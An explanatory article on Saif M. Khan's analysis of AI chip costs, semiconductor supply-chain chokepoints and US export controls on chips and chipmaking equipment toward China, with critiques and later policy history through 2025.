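# Saif M. Khan on AI chips, compute and semiconductor export controls

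## Khan's 2020 account of why AI depends on advanced chips

Saif M. Khan is an American technology policy analyst who argues that controlling advanced computer chips gives a country strong influence over who can build advanced artificial intelligence. He has two degrees in physics, one in law, and a decade of experience as an intellectual property lawyer. He became known for his work on chip policy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He later advised on chips and AI in the White House and the Commerce Department, and is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

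Khan's argument concerns compute, the computing power that large numbers of chips supply for training and running AI systems. It also concerns export controls, which forbid sending listed goods abroad without a government licence. He set out the technical side most fully in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, written with Alexander Mann and published by CSET in April 2020. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) condenses it into a few pages for policymakers. The figures in both papers reflect conditions in 2020, when training a leading system cost at most about $100 million.

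### Smaller transistors, rising costs

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying transistors, tiny switches that are either on or off. Smaller transistors switch faster, use less energy and fit more densely, so shrinking them improves every kind of chip. From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law, and chips became millions of times faster and more efficient. Manufacturers label each generation, or node, in nanometres (16 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm), with smaller numbers for denser, more efficient chips.

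By 2020 the chip industry was paying more for each advance and getting less from it. Several of Khan and Mann's figures on this appear in *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), a summary of their report by the Chinese technology site 雷锋网. Processor efficiency doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 and only every 2.6 years afterwards. The cost of chipmaking equipment rose 11 percent a year and the cost of designing a chip rose 24 percent, while the chip market grew 7 percent. Research effort, measured as spending divided by the salary of a skilled researcher, grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2015.

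Chipmakers drop out when their costs grow faster than their sales. GlobalFoundries stopped competing before it reached the most advanced nodes, which left TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States as the leading chipmakers. The economics that slowed Moore's Law therefore also reduced the number of suppliers, and Khan's policy argument depends on both facts.

The slowdown also changed which chips were worth designing. For decades, specialized chips had struggled to compete with general-purpose processors, or CPUs. Suppose a firm spent millions on a chip ten times as efficient as a CPU at one task. Ten times is a little over three doublings, so at the 1990s pace CPUs would have caught up in about five years, while selling in far larger numbers. At the slower pace, the lead lasts between eight and nine years, which gives the firm longer to recover the cost. AI then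 created demand for such chips. Khan noted that the computation used to train leading AI systems had doubled every few months since 2012.

### What an AI chip does differently

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which run largely by multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. Few of these multiplications depend on each other's results, and their order can be known in advance. A CPU handles a varied stream of instructions, many of which depend on the one before, and it devotes much of its circuitry to managing that variety. An AI chip gives up this flexibility and uses its transistors for thousands of simple arithmetic units that all calculate at the same time.

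AI chips also calculate less precisely. Neural networks work well enough with rounded numbers, so a designer can represent each number with 16 or 8 bits where scientific computing would use 32 or 64. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits makes room for about four times as many multipliers. The third difference is that designers put memory close to the arithmetic units, which sit idle until numbers arrive. Khan and Mann's example is a chip that stores an entire AI model on its own silicon. Makers of the largest AI chips now place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor for the same reason. Specialised programming languages also translate AI code efficiently for the hardware.

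CSET's definition of an AI chip covers three types. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally designed for drawing images and became the usual tool for training, the stage in which a system learns from data. Field-programmable gate arrays are chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture, and in 2020 they were used mostly for inference, which means running a trained system on new inputs. Application-specific integrated circuits are built for one fixed purpose and can be used for training or inference.

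Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. They calculated that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of CPU progress, since a thousand is about ten doublings and each takes 2.6 years at the slower pace of CPU improvement.

### The cost model

Khan and Mann argue that AI chips must be made at a recent node as well as be specialised. To support the claim about nodes, they modelled the cost of a hypothetical chip based on Nvidia's P100, a GPU that TSMC made at 16 nm with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. A chip of that size at 5 nm would hold 90.7 billion transistors. They then estimated the cost of the same 90.7 billion transistors at each older node, where they take up more silicon because the density is lower.

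TSMC does not publish its prices, so Khan and Mann inferred them from its accounts. They estimated that a 5 nm factory uses up $4,235 of capital in a year per wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut. Depreciation had historically made up 24.93 percent of TSMC's revenue, so they divided $4,235 by that share to get a price of about $17,000 per wafer. TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reproduced the manufacturing prices below. The last column adds the model's estimate of electricity.

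| Node | Mass production | Price per wafer | Price for 90.7 billion transistors | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 | $622 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | $5,992 | $274 | $404 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 | $242 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 | $194 |

A 5 nm wafer cost more than four times as much as a 16 nm wafer but carried nearly six times as many transistors, so each transistor cost less. That saving disappeared between 7 nm and 5 nm, where the manufacturing price per chip rose by $5. Design added $108 to each 5 nm chip, and packaging and testing added $80, for a total of $426.

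Someone who already owns the 16 nm version spends $622 a year to run it, while the 5 nm replacement would cost $194 a year to run. The replacement costs $426 to buy and saves $428 a year, so it pays for itself in almost exactly one year. After that, keeping the old chip is more expensive, even though it is already paid for. Replacing a 7 nm chip saves only $48 a year, so the new chip would take nearly nine years to pay for itself, three times the working life that Khan assumed for a chip.

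Khan wrote that chips from state-of-the-art processes are at least 10 times more cost-effective than older ones over three years. He counted everything at 16 nm and below as state of the art, a range that then covered four generations. In the comparison just given, the old 16 nm chip costs $1,866 over three years and the new one $1,008, a factor of less than two. The factor of ten appears only against much older technology. At 90 nm, the electricity bill in the model approaches $10,000 a year, more than any saving on the purchase could offset.

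The brief multiplies a factor of 10 from the node by a factor of 10 to 1,000 from specialisation, for a total of 100 to 10,000. The full report gives a more cautious range of "tens to thousands". Both ranges are fair estimates of how much more leading AI would cost on old or general-purpose hardware. A $50 million training run would cost $500 million at a factor of ten and $50 billion at a factor of a thousand. But a country cut off from the newest chips would probably use AI chips one or two generations behind rather than old CPUs, and its cost penalty would be far smaller than these ranges suggest.

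In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Scotten Jones (2020) criticized the method behind Khan and Mann's price estimates. His company sells competing cost models, so he had a commercial interest, but his objections are specific. Khan and Mann depreciated capital at about 25 percent a year indefinitely, whereas TSMC depreciates equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, after which the charge drops to zero. Khan and Mann also applied one set of cost ratios to every node, although profit margins differ between new and old nodes. Jones concluded that the estimates were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. If he is right, both errors made new chips look worse than they were, and correcting them would strengthen Khan's conclusion.

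Later estimates are close to the 2020 figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 on TSMC's 4NP process, which is related to 5 nm and used for Nvidia's B200 chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices of $16,000 for 5 nm and $30,000 for the 2 nm generation of 2025.

A more serious limit is that $426 is what the chip's designer pays. The buyer also pays the designer's profit, which is large in Nvidia's case, so a real data centre waits longer than the model implies for electricity savings to repay a purchase. Buyers care more about how much computing they get per dollar, and new chips have kept improving on that measure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and performs roughly 200 times as well, which Epoch AI calculates as 37 times the performance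 per dollar. Smaller transistors account for only part of that gain, because design matters too. *Defying Moore*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that architectural innovation at the old 12 nm node could contribute much of the improvement people expect from shrinking transistors. To the extent that this works, a country without access to 5 nm has another way to improve its chips.

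### From cost to control

A government that wants to slow the spread of AI technology could try to restrict software, data, algorithms or hardware. Khan and Mann thought the first three were poor targets. Anyone can copy a file, and researchers publish their methods, whereas chips are physical goods made in a small number of very expensive factories. By Khan's count, factories able to make state-of-the-art AI chips represented 8.5 percent of world capacity, and American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled essentially all of them. American firms also led in chip design and design software, while American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated the supply of chipmaking equipment.

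From this, Khan reasoned that because AI at scale needs leading-edge AI chips, and the United States and a few allies control their production, those countries can restrict the supply. His later work has been organised around this inference. He thought a concerted effort could keep China from producing such chips for at least a decade.

These claims differ in kind. The claim that specialised chips on recent nodes compute more cheaply is about engineering, and it could be right even if the cost model gets the size of the saving wrong. The concentration of suppliers was a fact in 2020, and TSMC still makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The figure of a decade was a forecast about Chinese industry and allied discipline. Khan's statement that the advantage "must be seized upon" was a political judgement, which does not follow from the cost model alone. It depends on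 views about China, what AI in Chinese hands would do, and how much lost trade and friction is acceptable.

### Algorithms against compute

Khan's account assumes that AI will keep needing large amounts of compute. That assumption came under public attack in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that matched or beat American competitors on several tests. In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, Jacob Davis (2025) used the release to criticize Khan and his former colleagues by name. Davis starts from a view then common in Washington, that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, and that more of one can make up for less of another. He argues that the CSET circle bet on compute. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the usual compute and money by relying on better algorithms, and many observers suspected that the American export controls had pushed Chinese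 researchers to look for them. On Davis's account, the policy rested on a mistaken theory and helped cause what it was meant to prevent.

Davis is right that the shortage gave Chinese firms a reason to use chips more efficiently and that a better algorithm can substitute for many chips, but it doesn't follow that chips stop mattering. Roughly, what a developer can achieve depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical compute. If DeepSeek makes its training ten times as efficient and publishes the method, as it largely did, an American laboratory with ten times the chips can adopt the method and stay ahead by the same factor as before. For Davis's conclusion to hold, either the better algorithms must stay in China or extra compute must stop being useful, and he argues for neither. He mentions the objection that R1 itself depended on China's limited stock of American chips, but calls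 it unconvincing without saying why.

The faster algorithms improve, the stronger the objection is. Epoch AI measures this by collecting data on the capabilities and training compute of leading models, then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate the software gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level in about fifteen months, provided the algorithms spread. A chip restriction then causes a delay, which its supporters have to renew by staying ahead. This is a much weaker effect than Khan's 2020 phrase "virtually impossible" suggests.

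But the search for better algorithms also uses compute. Laboratories find them by testing ideas, most of which fail, and every test runs on chips. Even when the final training run is modest, the experiments before it can use a great deal of compute.

Khan replies along similar lines in reports he co-wrote in 2025. IFP's October report on Nvidia's B30A chip describes access to large quantities of advanced AI chips as America's main advantage over China, while acknowledging that China excels in many other respects. The reports argue that a country with more compute can run more of the experiments that produce algorithms. It can also support more AI companies, so that its progress does not depend on the luck or talent of one firm, and run its models for longer and for more users. DeepSeek's R1 model illustrates this last point, since it gets better answers by working through long chains of reasoning,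 and each step uses computing power every time someone asks it a question.

The reply is persuasive, but it defends a different claim from the one in the 2020 report. That report addressed whether a developer without the latest chips could reach the frontier at all, and R1 is evidence against ruling that out. IFP's December 2025 report on Nvidia's H200 provides further evidence, finding that earlier generations of AI chips stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. The later reports address how much AI a country can develop and run, which depends more on the total number of chips it can get, including good chips that are no longer the newest, than on whether it can get the best one.

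## The 2020–2021 proposals to control chipmaking equipment

Between 2019 and 2021, Khan argued that restrictions on the supply of advanced chips should start with the machines that make them rather than the chips themselves. A country that can still buy the machines may respond to a ban on chips by building its own factories, which would make the ban ineffective. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that controls on AI chips would backfire unless controls on equipment came first.

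### Where China depended on others

Making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) divides the supply chain into three stages of production and the inputs they need. First, a company designs the chip with specialised software, often licensing ready-made design blocks from another firm. A factory, or fab, then builds the chip on a silicon wafer. Finally, a firm cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and encloses them in protective packages. The table gives the paper's figures for 2019, with each firm counted under the country of its headquarters.

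| Step or input | Share of the chain's value | Leaders | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 29.8% | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |
| Fabrication equipment | 14.9% | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Packaging and testing equipment | 2.4% | Japan 44%, US 23% | 9% |
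| Design software | 1.5% | US 96% | under 1% |
| Licensed design blocks | 0.9% | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Silicon wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |

Khan and his co-authors call an item a chokepoint if advanced chips require it and only the United States and its allies produce it. Khan kept design software as a backup, partly because Chinese firms could pirate software they already had, although it looks like the best candidate on market share alone. Chipmaking machines are harder to divert because they fill rooms and damage easily, and the manufacturer's staff usually help install them.

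He ranked lithography first among the machines. A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, and shines light through a patterned plate to transfer the pattern to the coating. Etching tools then carve that pattern into the film. The lithography machine therefore largely determines how small the circuits can be. In 2019 the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of EUV machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and which fabs need for mass production at 5 nm. ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only makers of DUV immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and which fabs use for nodes from 45 nm to 7 nm. Electron beams can draw equally fine patterns, but they draw without a plate and are much too slow for mass production.

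Lithography machines were also a practical target for export controls. Each type corresponds to a range of nodes, so a government can choose fairly precisely which generations of chip to block. A fab that cannot get the lithography machine also has little reason to buy the etching and deposition tools for the same production line.

China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had reportedly built a machine for 90 nm, but Chinese fabs were not using it for mass production. SMEE planned an immersion machine for 28 nm by 2021 or 2022.

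### The dependence strategy

Khan first proposed acting on this in a short CSET memo, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). Governments already required licences for lithography machines capable of 45 nm and below, but often granted them. He suggested that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could refuse most or all such licences for China. Chinese chipmaking would then eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or less. He thought China very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, because engineers learn the necessary skill by practice and cannot get it from blueprints. He conceded in a note that it was unclear how long China would need to acquire that skill through a concerted effort.

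In April 2020, Khan and his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn proposed a strategy for using the bottleneck described in the memo. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that Chinese fabs could not expand without new machines, and that the machines they had already imported would gradually wear out. Chinese companies would then have to buy advanced chips from American, Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers, whose governments could block sales to particular customers or for particular uses while allowing others.

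Khan and Flynn estimated that China would lose its fabs at 45 nm and below, which would reduce its share of world capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. When capacity is weighted more heavily toward advanced production, the share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

They also argued that toolmakers would lose little or no revenue in the long run. Global demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are located, so if China builds fewer fabs, companies elsewhere will build more and buy the same tools. This argument is weaker for subsidized purchases, because Chinese state money paid for more tools than the market would have supported, and nobody elsewhere would replace those extra sales. Khan acknowledged this in 2021, when he expected revenue to fall in the near term but long-term losses to be minimal.

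### How far to go

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) sets out the fullest version of the plan. The first aim was to slow the construction of Chinese fabs. If that failed, the allies could restrict design software and licensed designs to hold back Chinese chip designers. If either worked, they would then control who received finished chips.

A control also needs a threshold, and Khan compared four. The second column shows how much more expensive computing would be on the best chips China could still make than on 5 nm chips.

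| Nodes blocked | Cost penalty for China | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 | Khan's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective; China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective at least in the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
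| 5 nm and below | Under 2 times | None | Hard to overcome, but perhaps too small an effect |

Moving the control threshold from 28 nm to 16 nm would spare toolmakers most of the lost sales and still leave China paying five times as much. Khan called 45 nm the boldest choice and thought that 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer. The cost penalties come from the same kind of model as his 2020 estimates, so they are more reliable as a ranking than as exact figures.

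### Which chips China could still buy

Khan wanted most chip sales to China to continue, including sales of advanced chips, as long as buyers used them for peaceful commercial purposes. He would have blocked sales to the Chinese state, including the military, and to supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military. He would also have barred all Chinese buyers, including private firms, from using the chips for purposes such as military AI, cryptography, nuclear weapons design and AI surveillance.

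Khan proposed that sellers of the chips that train leading AI systems first report who was buying them and how many. Governments could then cut off developers who used AI for military purposes, or whose unsafe or unethical use of it might start a race to the bottom on safety. He also wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented very large amounts of computing power, since a Chinese buyer could otherwise set up an American shell company and use the chips remotely.

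This ban is much narrower than the one the US government adopted in October 2022, and narrower than the one Khan defended in 2025. In 2021 he warned that broad limits on chip sales could "severely and irreparably" harm the American industry. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese subsidies came to about $15 billion a year. Civilian sales would bring revenue to the leading firms and keep Chinese customers from turning to domestic fabs.

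Military buyers are hard to distinguish from commercial ones. A commercial company can buy chips for its website and later run a military customer's model on them, and a report filed at the time of sale would not show this. Khan's cloud proposal addresses a version of this problem outside China, but he says much less about how anyone would check on chips inside the country.

### Why the allies had to join

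The United States could not ban exports of machines that only Dutch and Japanese companies made. It could also do little by restricting its own tools alone if foreign rivals sold equivalents. After Washington restricted American sales to Huawei in May 2019, for example, Huawei began switching to other suppliers, and the leading American chip firms lost a median of 4 to 9 percent of their revenue. At a Commerce Department advisory meeting in July 2020, Khan said that acting without full agreement from all partners would be "worse than doing nothing at all", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020).

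Khan preferred controls that covered American etching, deposition and inspection tools as well as Dutch and Japanese lithography machines. Restricting its own tools would give the United States "skin in the game" when it asked its allies to give up sales. It would also be a safeguard, because China would have to replace many kinds of machine at once instead of putting all its money into lithography. If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could restrict other equipment alone, but Khan expected this to work for a shorter time because China was progressing faster in making that equipment. He suggested a new forum of seven chip-producing economies to coordinate the rules, because the existing 42-member export control arrangement included Russia and moved slowly.

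### The costs he expected

Khan acknowledged that toolmakers would lose revenue at first. By his figures, China accounted for 15 percent of revenue at ASML, 18 percent at Tokyo Electron and 29 percent at Applied Materials, an American firm. He also noted that companies might move operations to countries without controls, as satellite makers had done under earlier American rules. He proposed giving affected firms research grants equal to their lost gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods. Because firms would also save the direct cost of goods they didn't sell, the grants would leave them about as well off as before.

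China might also retaliate or put more money into replacing foreign technology. Khan thought the risk of China restricting exports of gallium, a metal that some specialised chips need, was only moderate because other countries could increase production. (China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023.) He accepted that China could increase its subsidies, recruitment and hacking to become self-sufficient, but he still forecast that it would need a decade or more to produce the most advanced machines. He also suggested that the allies could offer to loosen controls if China ended its chip subsidies.

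Khan generally favored precisely targeted controls. In a comment to the campaign group China Tech Threat, which CSET reproduces, he asked for controls that achieve their security goals "while minimizing collateral effects". *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a companion CSET report he wrote with Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson, applies this approach to components. It recommends restricting the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics that Chinese firms would otherwise import for their own lithography machines.

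By March 2021 Khan was presenting controls as one part of a larger programme. In *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Khan (2021) told senators that existing American leads "may not provide a durable strategic advantage". He asked for money for domestic chip factories, easier immigration for scientists, joint research with allies and tighter multilateral controls on equipment. He also wanted to look for ways to cooperate with competitors, including China, on AI safety. In the hearing transcript, *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2021), he supported a $37 billion chip programme as "an initial down payment". Asked about a broader China strategy, he said that preserving China's dependence on foreign chip technology would matter greatly in the years ahead.

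### The objection that chokepoints do not last

Ansgar Baums challenges the whole approach in the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). He traces the chokepoint idea to Flynn and Khan's 2020 articles and criticizes governments for basing policy on it without testing it. He says the term has no clear definition and reports that few people in the industry believe chokepoints last, since engineers can usually find more than one way to solve a problem.

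His main argument is that export controls gave Chinese chip suppliers the domestic customers that years of subsidies had not. The subsidies had produced poor results partly because Chinese companies did not want the products. Foreign equipment and chips were better and often cheaper, and a phone maker could not compete abroad with inferior parts. Once export controls removed the foreign option, Chinese companies needed their domestic suppliers to succeed, and Huawei sent engineers to help them improve. He argues that lifting the controls now would not reverse this, because Chinese firms have learned that foreign supply is unreliable.

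Khan gave a definition, so the complaint about definitions doesn't apply to him. But his definition covers only who makes what today. He relied on a forecast to judge how long that would last, and on this point Baums has a reasonable argument.

Beijing's ambition was older than the controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the Made in China 2025 programme's targets of producing DUV immersion machines domestically before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Baums knows this history, and his point still holds, because a government target is not the same as a paying customer. Consistent with his account, American Affairs, a policy journal, describes two groups of Chinese toolmakers, one led by Huawei, under heavy pressure to put more domestic tools into commercial production.

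### What China can make

So far the results differ by type of machine. In July 2025 Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET reported notable Chinese gains in some fabrication tools. CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* reports their conclusion that SMEE was still far behind ASML and Nikon and that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint". Fang (2025), in *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*, writes that they found little progress in Chinese lithography over five years. Khan had expected China to advance more slowly in lithography than in other tools. Money and motivated customers have helped Chinese firms with the easier machines, but the firms had not yet solved lithography, the hardest. Less than three years had passed since the broad controls of October 2022, however, and Khan's decade runs to about 2031.

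A country can, however, make advanced chips without making the machines itself. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* reports that the controls have kept EUV machines out of China. Yet SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and its main customer Huawei are producing near-frontier chips on imported DUV immersion machines. A fab can do this by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns, but each extra pass takes time and adds errors, so costs rise steeply. Baums cites Huawei's replacement of Qualcomm chips in its Mate 60 Pro phone as an example of China removing American technology, but the factory that made the replacement chips still depended on foreign machines.

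Khan had also asked for those machines to be off limits, but governments restricted them only in part. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls by early 2023, which an interviewee in War on the Rocks, a security affairs magazine, called a political success. But *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the bans on advanced DUV machines covered only certain Chinese companies and that others could still buy them. ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024. BIS also kept licensing equipment sales to SMIC after adding the company to its trade blacklist in 2020. Khan had said that such lenient licensing would keep controls from having much effect.

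SMIC's chips are therefore weak evidence that a full ban on immersion machines would have failed, and better evidence that such a ban is hard to get, because the machines go to ASML's largest market and the Dutch government has to bear much of the burden of a policy designed in Washington. Khan's remark about partial agreement being worse than nothing applies well here, because the controls gave Chinese firms a strong reason to replace foreign technology while leaving them able to buy much of the equipment they needed in the meantime.

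The fall he projected in China's share of world capacity has not happened either. Just Security, a law and policy journal, expects China to overtake Taiwan as the largest producer of older-generation chips by 2027. Khan and his co-authors wanted to restrict components in March 2021, and Congress was still considering the issue in November 2025, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes for chipmaking tools and their parts. One witness was Chris McGuire, a former White House official, whose statement, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), is about strengthening the equipment controls.

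## Khan's government service and the chip export controls, 2021–2025

Khan was a research fellow at CSET when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 March 2021. By one account, he joined the National Security Council (NSC), the president's national security staff, in April 2021. His title was director for technology and national security. According to an undated biography from ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he was also a visiting professor there while at the NSC.

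By 13 December 2023, Khan had moved to the Commerce Department as senior advisor to the Secretary, Gina Raimondo. He told a House committee about the department's AI work that day (Khan 2023, *Statement of Saif Khan*). IFP's *Saif Khan* also lists him as counselor to the Secretary, a title he apparently took later.

IFP also lists a post as senior advisor to the House Select Committee on the CCP but gives no dates. The House created that committee in 2023, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026), so Khan cannot have worked there before his White House job. He may have worked there between the White House and Commerce, or after leaving Commerce, but his published biographies do not make clear which.

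### His part in the controls

Khan's job titles alone do not show what part he had in writing the controls. The most specific account is a 2025 history by Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China, who interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. They place Khan in a group of CSET researchers who had joined the administration by 2021, along with Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. Officials had asked for work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, the group turned its ideas into a plan and extended it to AI chips. President Biden approved the controls by early 2022.

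Several former officials told Berman and Chen that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls because he got the departments involved to cooperate. According to CSET's announcement, Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security, which made him the senior official in Khan's field at the NSC. Berman and Chen write that Khan "helped design the Biden controls" but do not link him to any particular provision, so their account supports crediting him with a share of the design but not with writing a rule.

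### October 2022: chips and the means of making them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office responsible for export controls, restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main parts:

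- Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or goods for its supercomputers.
- They also needed one to supply Chinese fabs that made processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory chips beyond set limits. BIS would normally refuse if the fab was Chinese-owned and would judge foreign-owned fabs case by case.
- American citizens and companies ("US persons") could not help such fabs develop or make chips without a licence. This mattered because fabs rely on the toolmakers' own engineers for repairs and advice.
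- Exporters needed a licence for parts that Chinese firms would use to build chipmaking machines of their own.

The rule also covered some foreign goods. The foreign direct product rule, which the first Trump administration had used against Huawei, lets the United States require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American machines, so the United States could stop it from making restricted chips for Chinese designers.

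According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, BIS restricted chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so BIS used the connection-speed threshold to separate data-centre chips from those in game consoles.

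Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the A800's connection ran at 400 gigabytes per second and the H800's at 300, which made both chips legal to sell in China. CSET's guide to the next rule reports that BIS later concluded such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### October 2023: measuring the chip itself

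In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test. It kept total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres.

TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip performs half as many operations. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold of 4,800, which equals the 2022 limit of 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

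If BIS had limited only TPP, designers could have avoided the limit by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. The H100's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 19. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below the threshold, but the same density, because its area would also shrink to a quarter. BIS therefore also restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density was 5.92 or more, so the quarter-size chip would still need a licence. Mounting several small chips on one circuit board would not avoid the rule either, because BIS counts their combined performance.

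Using density also let BIS lower the TPP limit without controlling too many chips. CSET notes that a TPP limit of 1,600 alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control.

The 2023 rule extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying chips for a data centre it owned abroad, but it could still rent computing power from a foreign cloud company.

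Officials argued for months over where to set the limits. One of Berman and Chen's sources said that Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and the other three agencies involved rejected the idea. Khan moved from the White House to Commerce at some point that year, so his job titles do not show which side he was on.

### December 2024 and January 2025: memory and the rest of the world

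TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not how fast memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times the figure that CSIS gives for conventional memory. In December 2024, BIS banned exports of HBM2E and later generations of this memory to China. The memory was a chokepoint in Khan's sense because two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supplied 91 percent of the market in 2023, the American company Micron supplied the rest, and Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E. Huawei's leading AI chips depended on high-bandwidth memory from Samsung.

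BIS also extended its equipment controls to more foreign-made machines, exempting Japan and the Netherlands, and added 140 companies to its trade blacklist. New guidance addressed a weakness of narrowly targeted controls. SMIC had linked an advanced fab to an older-generation one with an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so a machine sold legally to the older fab could help make advanced chips. The guidance required sellers to check for such connections.

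The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, applied to most of the world. Officials feared that China was obtaining chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes controls on who could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. Only 18 close allies would have been exempt, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025).

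Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told Berman and Chen that the more American technology a country has, the more of it is likely to reach China, but that tighter limits could leave markets open for Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration put more weight on the second risk and rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. According to Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Commerce acknowledged a year later that suspending the rule had allowed Chinese firms to buy high-end AI components without a licence.

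### How the rules compare with Khan's proposals

| Subject | Khan, 2019–2021 | Government policy, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese fabs | Restrict it; possible thresholds from 45 to 5 nm | Restricted for fabs at 16/14 nm and below |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Restrict key components | Licence required |
| Chip design | Hold software controls in reserve | Foreign fabs barred from making restricted chips for Chinese designers |
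| Allies | Secure full agreement | United States acted first; Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 |
| Cloud computing | Check the identity of large customers | Commerce was drafting such a rule in December 2023 |
| Advanced AI chips | Sell to peaceful commercial buyers; block military and abusive uses | Licences normally refused for every buyer in China |

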